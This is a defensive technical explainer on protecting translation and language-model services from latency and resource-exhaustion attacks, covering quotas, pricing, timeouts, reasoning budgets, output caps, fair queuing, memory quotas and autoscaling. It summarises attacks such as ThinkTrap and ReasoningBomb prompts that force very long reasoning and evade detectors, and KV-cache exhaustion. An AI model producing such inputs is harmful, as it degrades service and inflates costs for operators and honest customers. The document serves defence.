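| Azure, language model | 5,000 characters per text | Depends on the capacity the customer sets up | Input and output tokens |
| Google, conventional model | 30,000 characters | 6 million characters and 6,000 requests per minute | Input characters |
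| Google, Translation LLM | 30,000 characters | 900 requests per minute | Input and output characters |
| Amazon Translate | 10,000 bytes | No real-time rate in its quota table | Characters |

Microsoft counts a text once for every target language, so 3,000 characters translated into three languages count as 9,000. It sets no limit on simultaneous requests to the conventional model. Its custom models have a tighter limit of 3,600 characters per second. The Google figures are for the advanced edition of the API. The basic edition allows 300,000 requests per minute, but the two editions share the limit on characters.

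Google Cloud limits requests per minute for its Translation LLM, but not characters. At 900 requests of 30,000 characters each, a customer could in principle submit 27 million characters per minute. The conventional model is several times faster, yet the comparable figure for it is only 6 million. Google may well have other safeguards that it doesn't publish, but the example shows that a limit on requests can allow more work than it appears to.

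Amazon Translate measures request size in bytes and allows up to 10,000 per real-time request. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three, so the limit is about 10,000 letters of English or 3,300 Chinese characters. According to AWS's *Amazon Translate doubles its synchronous real-time text translation limits to 10,000 bytes* (2022), the limit was 5,000 bytes until December 2022, and AWS still gives the old figure on another page. AWS's *Amazon Translate endpoints and quotas* lists quotas for batch jobs (10 at once), terminology files and sample translations, but none for the rate of real-time requests. The price is also unclear from secondary sources. An anonymous *Translation API Pricing Calculator* lists $15, apparently per million characters.

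Large language-model APIs charge by the token. Google Cloud prices Gemini models per million tokens, with separate rates for input and output. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview* lists separate rates for input, cached input and output for OpenAI's models. Rate limits for these APIs usually count both requests and tokens, and they vary too much by model and customer to give a single figure to compare with the translation quotas.

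### Who pays for a very long translation

When a service charges by input characters, a longer output adds nothing to the price. Microsoft says of its conventional translator that "The length of the response doesn't matter". *AI Translator*, a guide from the cost-management company Turbo360, gives a rate of $10 per million characters. At that rate, translating a 50-character text costs a twentieth of a cent, whether the translation has 50 characters or 5,000.

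For its Translation LLM, by contrast, Google charges $10 per million characters of input and another $10 per million characters of output, according to *Cloud Translation pricing*. Google considers this equivalent to the price of its conventional model, which is about right for an ordinary sentence because the translation is roughly as long as the source. A 50-character text with a 50-character translation costs a tenth of a cent. The same text with a 5,000-character translation costs about 5 cents, or 50 times as much.

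Language-model services charge for long answers too. CloudZero, another cost-management company, lists OpenAI's o3 at $8 per million output tokens, including hidden reasoning.

Charging for output makes an attack more expensive but does not always prevent it. Wang and colleagues reason that an attack is worthwhile only if the damage exceeds what the attacker pays. Their own attack, however, was too cheap for price alone to deter it. Pricing also does nothing when someone else gets the bill, as when the attacker uses a stolen key or plants a puzzle in a hotel review.

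Failed requests are another gap. Google Cloud charges for Gemini only when a request succeeds. This is fair to honest customers, but if a server works on a request for a minute and then returns an error, the provider pays for that minute. An operator can leave failed requests free and still subtract the machine time they used from the customer's rate limit.

Operators also need to guard against overuse of free functions. Microsoft doesn't count requests that only detect a text's language or split it into sentences, but it reserves the right to restrict customers who make more than 100 of these requests for every request it counts.

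### Stopping a request that runs too long

Shumailov and colleagues proposed a simple defence. Before launch, the operator measures how much time or energy the model uses on natural inputs and sets a threshold from the results. Any request that exceeds the threshold ends with an error message. On their WMT16 English–German translator, a 0.3-second cut-off would have reduced the slowdown from about 24-fold to little more than threefold.

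The threshold determines how many ordinary requests fail. Setting it at the 99.9th percentile of natural inputs makes one in a thousand fail, which is 10,000 a day for a service that handles 10 million.

Elapsed time is awkward to limit because it depends on the hardware and on how busy the server is. Feng and colleagues found no time limit in any of the model configuration files they collected, which they attribute to the dependence on hardware. If the time per token doubles during an overload, ordinary requests also start to hit the cut-off, and the defence produces errors when customers are already having trouble. Energy is even more awkward to limit on a shared accelerator, because one chip works on many requests together and no meter measures each request's use separately.

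A cap on output tokens avoids both problems because it allows the same number of decoder runs however fast or busy the hardware is. It doesn't cover prompt processing, which needs its own limit on input.

A timeout is still useful as a second line of defence, provided that it stops the computation. Many timeouts only stop the front-end server from waiting for the model. If the server gives up after 10 seconds but the model takes 60 to finish, the customer gets an error and the accelerator spends another 50 seconds on an answer that nobody will read. If the customer tries again during that time, two copies of the same request run at once. Microsoft does not specify whether its standard translation models stop working on a request at the 15-second maximum. Operators can test their own servers by starting a long answer, disconnecting, and checking whether the request leaves the batch and frees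 its memory.

Even a timeout that works as intended can leave work unfinished. Gu and colleagues mention Ultralytics, a package for finding objects in pictures, which skips the rest of a batch when time runs out. This frees the machine but leaves some pictures without results.

### Reasoning budgets

Reasoning is harder to cap than translation because the operator can't tell in advance how much reasoning a question needs. The methods also vary widely in strength, and Gu and colleagues warn against treating them as equivalent.

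The weakest way to limit reasoning is to ask the model to be brief. Concise CoT does this, and it shortened answers by about 48% with hardly any loss of accuracy outside mathematics. But the model may ignore the instruction, and a hostile customer may be able to remove or contradict it. CoT-Valve changes the model itself, adding an adjustable setting for the length of its reasoning. On a set of school mathematics problems, it cut the average from 741 to 225 tokens, and accuracy fell by less than 0.2%. This is a large saving on ordinary questions, but it isn't guaranteed on hostile ones. Conformal Thinking stops the reasoning when a statistical test indicates that the model is confident enough or that more reasoning is unlikely to help. Its guarantee holds only under the assumptions of the test.

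A token limit is only enforced if a program counts the tokens and stops the model. The "reasoning effort" settings that some providers offer seem to work more like requests for brevity, since planted problems still made o1 reason for much longer at the low setting.

A hard token budget needs to leave room for the answer. If reasoning and answer share a limit of 4,000 tokens and the reasoning uses all of them, the customer pays for 4,000 tokens and gets no answer. Capping reasoning at 3,500 tokens leaves 500 for the model to at least give its best answer so far. That answer may be poor, and customers with difficult questions lose the most.

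### Caps before and after the work

A cap protects a machine only if it is applied before the compute-heavy step. Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit the work entering a stage, from emission caps, which limit the results leaving it.

The main example comes from software that finds objects in pictures. The model proposes thousands of boxes that might contain an object, and a later stage compares the boxes and throws out duplicates. In the simplest version, 10,000 boxes require about 50 million comparisons. Keeping only the best 1,000 boxes before this stage reduces that to about 500,000, but keeping only 10 boxes after it doesn't reduce the number at all, because the comparisons have already been made.

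Published results are easy to misread for this reason. When researchers lowered one program's limit on final boxes from 300 to 10, four latency attacks that had produced 152 to 300 boxes produced only 6 to 8. The program applied this limit after the comparisons, so the lower counts don't show that the attacks were defeated. The attacked stage may have done just as much work, though the next stage received fewer boxes.

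In text generation the two kinds of cap coincide, as long as the software really stops at the limit. A server that halts the model at 500 tokens saves all the later steps. One that lets it write 5,000 tokens and returns the first 500 saves nothing except bandwidth. The wording of published limits often leaves this open, as with Google's limit on translations that follow a customer's own examples. (On its page about quotas, Google Cloud gives that limit as 30,000 characters, ten times the figure mentioned earlier.)

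An admission cap can work very well if it comes before the slow work. TrackShield, the video-tracking defence discussed earlier, also limits how many objects the tracker compares between frames. Under attack, this limit alone cut the time for the tracking stage from 140 to 12.6 milliseconds. It helped much less in a different tracker, which ran a slow check of each object's appearance before applying the cap. That check took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds the stage needed under attack.

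Capping each call separately doesn't cap the whole task. An agent limited to 2,000 tokens per call can still produce 80,000 tokens in one task if it makes 40 calls. The agent needs a token budget for the entire task, and every call should count against it.

### Output limits scaled to the input

Feng and colleagues reject a low maximum length as a fix for runaway translation. They consider it impractical because legitimate translations vary too much in length, as in the United Nations documents described earlier.

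This is a good argument against a low *fixed* limit. It is much weaker against one that grows with the input:

limit = k × m + c

Here m is the number of input tokens, k is the largest reasonable ratio of output to input, and c is a small allowance for very short texts. Feng and colleagues' table gives an idea of k. The last column applies the highest ratio to a text of 10 tokens.

| Translation | Ratio, 90th percentile | Highest ratio | Limit for 10 input tokens |
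|---|---|---|---|
| French–English | 1.47 | 3.00 | 30 |
| Chinese–English | 3.00 | 8.26 | 83 |
| Chinese–Spanish | 2.68 | 8.50 | 85 |
| Chinese–French | 2.85 | 8.29 | 83 |
| Chinese–Russian | 5.00 | 13.75 | 138 |

Even the most generous of these limits is about a quarter of the usual fixed maximum of 512. (The paper doesn't specify which length it divides by which. If the ratios are input to output, nearly all translations were at most twice as long as their source, and the limits could be lower still.)

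An attacker can raise this limit a little by choosing text that breaks into many tokens. With k = 3 and c = 10, a 16-character text that should have 4 tokens gets a limit of 22. If punctuation turns it into 16 tokens, the limit rises to 58, about a ninth of 512. The operator could also base the limit on characters, which the attacker can't inflate this way.

The right k depends on the languages, the tokenizer and the kind of text (United Nations documents differ from hotel reviews, for example), so operators would have to measure it on their own traffic. None of the experiments described here has tested a scaled limit against an attack. But operators can apply one without guessing which users are hostile, and for translation it looks like the best trade-off of all the caps.

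A cap on output based on input length doesn't suit chatbots, where a ten-word question may need a thousand-word answer. Operators can set limits by task instead. A hotel's assistant, for example, has no reason to write more than a few hundred words about the pool, whatever a guest asks.

### Filters that look for hostile inputs

An operator can also try to recognise and refuse hostile inputs instead of limiting everyone. Feng and colleagues extended the earlier classifier for altered sentences to all nine of their models. It again added at most 1% overhead to an ordinary request. Its accuracy was above 97% in most tests and lowest, at 83.65%, for one-character changes on the sentence-completion model FLAN-T5.

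These figures make the classifier look better than it is, because the test was as easy as in the earlier study. It also used equal numbers of normal and altered sentences, so guessing would have scored 50%. On a real service, where nearly all requests are normal, a detector that refuses 2% of normal requests turns away 20 times as many of them as a length cap at the 99.9th percentile.

Gu and colleagues cite ReasoningBomb, an attack that produces prompts designed to cause very long reasoning. In 99.8% of attempts it got past a detector that checked the prompt, in 98.7% one that checked the output, and in 98.4% one that checked both. They take this as a reason to doubt those particular detectors, not all future ones. More generally, they argue that an attacker can search for inputs that a detector misclassifies, but no prompt can make a model exceed a limit on its output tokens.

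Another common proposal is to filter by perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/m) × Σ ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to each of the m tokens, based on the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Random strings can have a perplexity in the thousands, so a perplexity filter should catch many of the sponge examples found by genetic search.

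A perplexity filter would probably miss the subtler attacks. If one altered letter in a 30-token sentence with a perplexity of 20 turns a token into one with a probability of 1 in 20,000, the perplexity rises only to about 25, well within the range of normal writing. Plain requests for long answers and planted logic puzzles may not raise it at all. But product codes, unusual names, misspellings and languages that the filter's model handles poorly can all score high, so the filter might mostly reject harmless text.

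### What customers can do

The hotel has less control than its translation provider, but its own software determines how a slow reply affects the website. The hotel can start by sending less text to the provider. Most reviews never change, so it can translate each one once and store the result. This also saves money, because Microsoft charges the same for a repeated translation as for a new one.

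The hotel also needs to limit the length of each review and the number each guest can submit. Google Cloud has per-user quotas, but when the hotel's server sends requests through a service account, that account counts as the user. All guests then share one quota, and without these limits, one guest who submits thousands of reviews can use it up for everybody.

To limit their bills, customers can lower their Google quotas below the default, which allows unlimited characters per day on the conventional model. Microsoft offers usage alerts. For a website that can't work without translation, an alert is safer than a hard stop, but someone has to read the alert.

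A timeout should be based on how long a reader will wait. Azure typically translates short texts in a fraction of a second, so a two-second timeout will rarely cut off a good reply. When the timeout expires, the software should also close the connection so the provider can stop processing the request.

Retries need more care, because they add load when the service can least handle it. The usual method is to double the maximum wait after each failure and pick a random time within it:

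wait = random number between 0 and min(M, b × 2^k)

where k is the number of retries so far, b is the starting delay and M is a ceiling. With b at 1 second, the successive maximums are 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. The random choice keeps thousands of customers from all returning at the same moment. Only one part of the software should retry. If the website, a translation library and a gateway each make three attempts, a single page view can turn into 27 requests.

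Google returns error code 403 when a customer exceeds a quota, and many programs treat that code as a permanent refusal. Trying again will work after a minute if the customer exceeded a per-minute quota, but not until midnight Pacific time if it was a daily quota. Google returns 400 when a text is too long, and sending the same text again will not help.

A text that times out repeatedly while others go through is probably slow to translate, and the software should set it aside. It can then send the text to a second provider, since inputs that slow one model seldom slow another as much. Switching all traffic to the second provider works only if the hotel's quota there is large enough for the full load. If both providers fail, the website can show the review in its original language.

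## Fair scheduling, isolation and spare capacity

Once a request has passed the rate limits, the server's scheduler decides when it runs. Many servers take requests in order of arrival, so the customer who sends the most work gets the most service. Other scheduling methods reduce different kinds of delay, but nearly all of them can make service worse for some honest customers.

| Method | Delay it reduces | Main cost | Who may suffer | Evidence |
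|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair queuing | Waits caused by one heavy customer | Slower long answers | Customers with long texts | Hostile requests: worked against one attacker, not several |
| Letting smaller requests pass | Waits behind a request that doesn't fit in memory | Depends on predicting when memory will be free | Customers with long texts | Ordinary traffic, mostly simulated |
| Memory quotas | Waits and interruptions when the KV cache fills | Memory that stays empty | Customers with very long texts | Design only |
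| Priority and load shedding | Waits for protected customers | Refused requests | Customers in the lowest class | Language models: ordinary overload only |
| Separate pools | Short requests stuck behind long ones | Idle machines | Customers with long texts | Queueing theory |
| Dedicated machines | All delay from other customers | Idle machines | Customers who can't afford them | Follows from the separation |
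| Spare capacity | Waits and interruptions | More hardware | Everyone, through higher prices | Hostile requests: eight GPUs stopped one attack |

### Fair queuing by tokens served

Fair queuing comes from computer networks. Every customer with work waiting gets an equal share of the service, and the others can use whatever a customer leaves. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, adapted it to language models with an algorithm called the Virtual Token Counter (VTC). Because nobody knows an answer's length in advance, the server charges customers for tokens as it processes them:

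1. Each customer has a counter, which starts at zero.
2. When the batch has room, the server looks at the customers with requests waiting, picks the one with the lowest counter and starts that customer's oldest request. It adds the number of input tokens to the counter, then repeats this step until the next request doesn't fit in memory.
3. After each decoding step, it adds 2 to a customer's counter for every output token that customer received. Output counts double because it takes more work than input.
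4. When a customer with nothing waiting sends a new request, the server raises their counter to at least the lowest one among the customers already waiting. Otherwise someone could stay silent for a week and then claim a week's service at once.

Suppose the hotel and an attacker share a server with two places, and both always have requests waiting. A hotel review has 20 input and 20 output tokens, so it counts as 20 + 2 × 20 = 60. An attack request has 20 input and 2,000 output tokens, so it counts as 4,020. If the counters are equal, the hotel goes first.

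| Step | What happens | Hotel's counter | Attacker's counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The server starts one request from each | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | The first review ends, the counters are equal, and a second review starts | 60, then 80 | 60 |
| 40 | The second review ends, and the attacker has the lower counter and gets the place | 120 | 100, then 120 |
| 2,000 | The first attack request ends, and the hotel gets the place | 120, then 140 | 7,960 |

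The hotel now gets every free place until its counter catches up, about 130 reviews later, but it has already waited 1,960 steps, or 39 seconds at 0.02 seconds per step. The attacker got the second place because the server had counted only 40 of the first request's 2,000 output tokens, and kept it because VTC never interrupts a request that has started. With a bigger batch of 16 places, the same rules would leave the hotel at least four places throughout.

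If two customers both have requests waiting throughout some period, the service they receive during it can differ by at most

2 × max(w_in × L, w_out × M)

where w_in and w_out are the weights for input and output tokens, L is the longest input allowed and M is the number of tokens that fit in the running batch. With weights of 1 and 2 and room for 10,000 tokens, as in most of Sheng and colleagues' tests, the limit is 40,000, which equals 20,000 output tokens. That is a lot over one minute and very little over a day. They also proved that no scheduler can guarantee less than half this gap if it never interrupts requests and never leaves usable memory empty.

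A customer with nothing waiting or running also has a guarantee. Their next request will start within

(n − 1) × 2 × max(w_in × L, w_out × M) / a

seconds, where n is the number of customers and a is the server's lowest processing rate in weighted tokens per second. At 1,000 per second, this is 40 seconds with two customers and nearly 13 minutes with 20. The other customers can't lengthen it by sending more requests, but each additional customer does.

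Actual waits were much shorter than these worst cases. In one test on a small model, a customer sent 30 requests per minute while a second, "ill-behaved" customer raised its rate until its demand exceeded half the server's capacity. The first customer's response time hardly changed. Sheng and colleagues also replayed traffic from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, as if it came from 27 customers. The table compares VTC with serving requests in order of arrival and with limiting requests per minute. A smaller gap means more equal service.

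| Method | Largest gap in service | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 760 | 777 |
| VTC | 368 | 779 |
| 5 requests per minute | 144 | 340 |
| 20 requests per minute | 447 | 694 |
| 30 requests per minute | 694 | 747 |

The strictest limit gave the most equal service, but it cut the server's throughput by more than half. VTC halved the gap in service without reducing throughput, and took only about 100 lines of code to implement.

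### Fair queuing against attackers

The ill-behaved customer in that test sent many ordinary requests, each with 256 input tokens and 256 output tokens. Li, Wang and colleagues tested a scheduler based on VTC against their own ThinkTrap prompts, which make answers very long. They ran a 70-billion-parameter model on eight accelerators and sent 10 hostile requests per minute. Unlike the original VTC, their version interrupts a request after every 1,024 tokens and moves it to the back of the queue.

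This protected the service from a single attacker. A detector that looked for repeated phrases did much worse in the same experiment, and the service collapsed after several tens of hostile prompts. But the scheduler also slowed honest customers who needed long answers. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes ten turns, so it goes to the back of the queue nine times, and if each wait lasts 5 seconds, the answer takes 45 seconds longer. (One passage in the paper describes the server as ending requests at the limit instead of pausing them. In that case it would be a length cap, and the long answers would never arrive.)

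With several attackers at once, ordinary users again waited a long time for their first token. Equal shares make this hard to avoid. If n ordinary customers and k attacking accounts all have requests waiting, the attackers receive

k / (k + n)

of the service. With 10 ordinary customers, one attacking account gets 9% and 90 accounts get 90%. VTC also has a weighted version, which could give unverified accounts a tenth of a normal share. The 90 accounts would then get 47%, but honest new customers would also get only a tenth of a share.

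Khan, Jain and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ensuring Fair LLM Serving Amid Diverse Applications* that abusers should not get an equal share. Their system, FairServe, refuses requests from customers who exceed a limit, but only when the KV cache is overloaded and never partway through a task that needs several model calls. It also measures service relative to the normal request length for each application. On recorded traffic from Microsoft Copilot, 0.93% of users had to queue with FairServe, compared with about 10% under VTC. Yet the time to first token (TTFT) differed by only about 0.1%, so the benefit may have been small for most users.

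FairServe would probably miss a latency attack because its limits are based on the number of requests. In the Copilot data, 99% of users sent fewer than 100 requests per minute, and ThinkTrap needed only 10 per minute.

*Equinox* (2025) argues that token counts cannot serve as a universal measure of fairness. It proposes separate counters for the service that users experience and the resources they consume.

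Wang and colleagues expect fair queuing to remove most of the queue blocking that their Fill and Squeeze attack causes. They do not expect it to fix slow token output, because running requests keep their memory and the accelerator still has to read it at every step. They also warn that aggressive fairness may starve honest users with long texts. Under VTC, for example, a 100,000-token document immediately adds 100,000 to its sender's counter. If the hotel has enough reviews waiting, it can then have more than 1,600 of them translated before that sender gets another turn. Wang and colleagues based their predictions on an analysis of how schedulers work and left testing to future work.

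### Letting smaller requests go first

If the server starts smaller requests whenever the one at the front of the queue doesn't fit in memory, those requests may take all the memory as it becomes free, and the large one may never start.

Adnan, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, avoid this by reserving memory for the blocked request. Their scheduler estimates when enough running answers will have finished and calculates how much memory will be left over:

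spare = free now + freed by then − needed by the blocked request

In their example, the blocked request needs 1,900 blocks of memory, 600 are free, and running answers will release 1,500 within 3 seconds. That will make 2,100 blocks available, 200 more than the blocked request needs, so two requests of about 70 blocks each can start immediately without delaying it.

How much this helps depends on the model. When Adnan and colleagues overloaded two models, 12% of the late first tokens on one and 59% on the other came from requests that had waited behind a blocked request. But the estimate relies on typical answer lengths. If an attacker made an answer run ten times longer than usual, it would hold its memory well past the predicted time, and the reservation would fail. The evaluation replayed ordinary traffic, mostly in a simulator, so it doesn't show how often reservations would fail this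 way. Wang and colleagues add that an attacker could send small requests to take the places that skipping opens up.

Some schedulers go further and always favour short requests. On one large model, this raised the share of prompts under 1,000 tokens that met their target from 62.8% to 83.4%, but lowered it from 34.2% to 16.3% for prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. The overall share rose, so an operator who looked only at that figure would miss the decline for long prompts.

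Cascade is designed to balance the two groups, but it can't create capacity. It never drops late requests, but serves them after those that can still meet their targets. In one overloaded simulation, the median TTFT was 0.52 seconds and the 90th percentile was about an hour. Most customers who waited that long would have been better off if the service had refused their requests immediately.

### Memory quotas

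A per-customer memory quota limits each customer's use of the KV cache, the memory that Fill and Squeeze exhausts. Suppose the cache holds 100,000 tokens and each customer may use 10,000. An attacker's answers then leave 90,000 tokens for everyone else, however long they run. The quota still lets the hotel process 250 reviews of 40 tokens at once, but it prevents a law firm from processing a 50,000-token contract.

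The operator could let customers exceed their quotas while memory is free. The server must then interrupt those customers' requests when others need the space, and the law firm may have to start again. Sheng and colleagues describe the same trade-off for VTC, where limiting each customer's memory makes service more equal but can leave some memory unused.

Ten accounts with 10,000 tokens each can still fill the cache. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend a quota for each real person or company, set below the level at which the server starts to block requests. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) specifies quotas for the whole cache, each department and each user's session on an organisation's shared machine. According to the paper, PagedAttention, vLLM's method of allocating memory, enforces no quotas between customers.

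A quota limits how much memory a customer uses, whereas cache isolation stops customers from reusing one another's stored work. This protects privacy, but the server must process more prompts from scratch. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that full isolation increased time to first token (TTFT) by about 50% on one large model and 118% on another. Isolating only sensitive text reduced these increases to 12% and 34%.

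Customers may also share a gateway in front of the model. *Cooldown Landmines* (2026) studies attacks in which one customer interferes with another through such a gateway. A memory quota on the model server can't prevent these attacks.

### Priority classes and load shedding

Priority classes let the operator decide in advance whose requests wait during an overload. Load shedding means refusing some requests so that the rest finish on time.

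*Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms* (Cunningham, 2026) combines the two. Each customer has an allowance of tokens per second, KV cache and simultaneous requests. "Guaranteed" customers always keep their allowance, "elastic" ones may temporarily get less, and "spot" customers use whatever is left. The gateway refuses excess requests before they reach the model.

In a test on a server with 16 places, two guaranteed customers wanted six places each and a spot customer wanted ten. Without admission control, the queue grew to 34 requests and the 99th-percentile (P99) TTFT exceeded 19 seconds. With admission control, the guaranteed customers' P99 stayed below 1.2 seconds, while the gateway refused 47% of the spot customer's requests during the overload.

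A system with no limits is easy to improve on, and Cunningham acknowledges that fixed limits could give similar results under steady demand. Priorities are more useful when capacity changes. In a second test, half the server's capacity failed. A coding assistant that needed fast replies had no requests refused for low priority, while a data-processing job that could wait had 317 refused. To keep that job from being refused service indefinitely, the system roughly quadrupled its priority as the shortfall continued.

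Both tests used short requests, so the overload came from the number of requests. The gateway checks the maximum answer length against the customer's allowance before it admits a request, which should limit a latency attack too. But priority classes depend on what customers have bought, so an attacker with a stolen key to a guaranteed account gets the same protection as its owner.

It is best to refuse a request before the server has done any work on it. *Cap-and-Track* (2026) notes that the serving system Mooncake rejects requests early based on predicted load. A latency attack makes that prediction too low, because the request appears to need little computation when it arrives. Refusing the longest requests first frees the most capacity per refusal, but customers with long documents again lose the most.

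Customers can also set priorities for their own requests. The hotel might put guests' chat questions ahead of old reviews that it translates overnight. In *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits* (2026), a scheduler that accounted for the provider's limits cut the slowest response times for high-priority work about eightfold under ordinary load.

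### Separate pools and dedicated machines

An operator can send long requests to machines of their own. In the earlier example of a single translation server, one 6-second request every 20 seconds raised the mean wait from 0.05 to 4.6 seconds. If a second machine takes the slow requests, the ordinary ones again wait 0.05 seconds, and the slow ones wait

0.05 × 36 / (2 × (1 − 0.3)) ≈ 1.3 seconds

The price is a machine that sits idle 70% of the time.

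Sorting requests is harder for language models, because the server can measure the length of the prompt in advance but not the length of the answer. A short hostile prompt would go to the pool for short requests even if its answer would be long. The operator can cap the length of answers in that pool and make customers request the other pool when they need more. This protects the hotel's reviews, but attackers can request the long pool too, and its honest users then bear the whole delay.

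Dedicated machines completely protect one customer from the others, but they sit idle whenever that customer has no work, so few small businesses can justify them. They also do not help if the hostile text comes from the customer's own users. If a guest posts a review containing text designed to be slow to process, a hotel with one dedicated machine has less capacity to absorb it than a large shared service would.

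### Spare capacity

Doubling the number of GPUs more than doubles the memory left for the KV cache, because the model's weights take up a fixed amount. For example, an 8-billion-parameter model with 16 gigabytes of weights might run on 48-gigabyte GPUs, with the server allowed to use 90% of their memory. Two GPUs would then leave about 70 gigabytes for the KV cache, four would leave 157 and eight would leave 330.

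Wang and colleagues' attack did much less damage when the model ran on four GPUs instead of two, and it failed with eight. They explain that with four, the attacker could no longer trigger repeated interruptions and had to keep sending expensive long requests just to fill the memory. With eight, they say, ordinary requests took the available places so quickly that few hostile ones got in.

The team tested only one attack strength on a single eight-GPU machine, so a stronger attack might still have succeeded. Spare capacity also shrinks as ordinary traffic grows. When the team reproduced real traffic patterns, attacking at busy times cost about 40% less because other customers had already filled part of the memory. Operators need to measure spare capacity at the daily peak, not on average.

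### When scaling turns a slowdown into a bill

With automatic scaling, a service rents more machines when load rises and releases them when load falls. This works well for a popular launch, when the extra customers pay for the extra machines, but the service loses money when the requests bring in less than they cost to run.

In the earlier comparison of overloads, a provider had 50 accelerators at a load of 0.8, and an attacker added two 10-second requests per second. To bring the load back to 0.8, the provider needs 75 accelerators. If each costs $3 per hour (an invented price), the extra 25 cost $75 per hour, or $54,000 over 30 days. If the attacker sends 50-character texts to a translation service that charges $10 per million input characters, the 7,200 hostile requests per hour bring in only $3.60. Other customers may notice nothing, since the extra accelerators absorb the slowdown and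 the provider bears the expense.

Scaling also takes time. A new machine has to start and load the model, and the queue keeps growing until it is ready.

Capping the number of machines limits the bill, but the delay returns once the service reaches the cap. The operator then needs one of the other methods to decide who waits. Cunningham's system sets a cap and uses the same allowances for admission and scaling, so a customer who sends more than they have bought can't make the operator rent machines without limit. If the hotel runs its own model on rented machines, it has to set the cap itself, because the cloud company will charge for every machine added during the attack.
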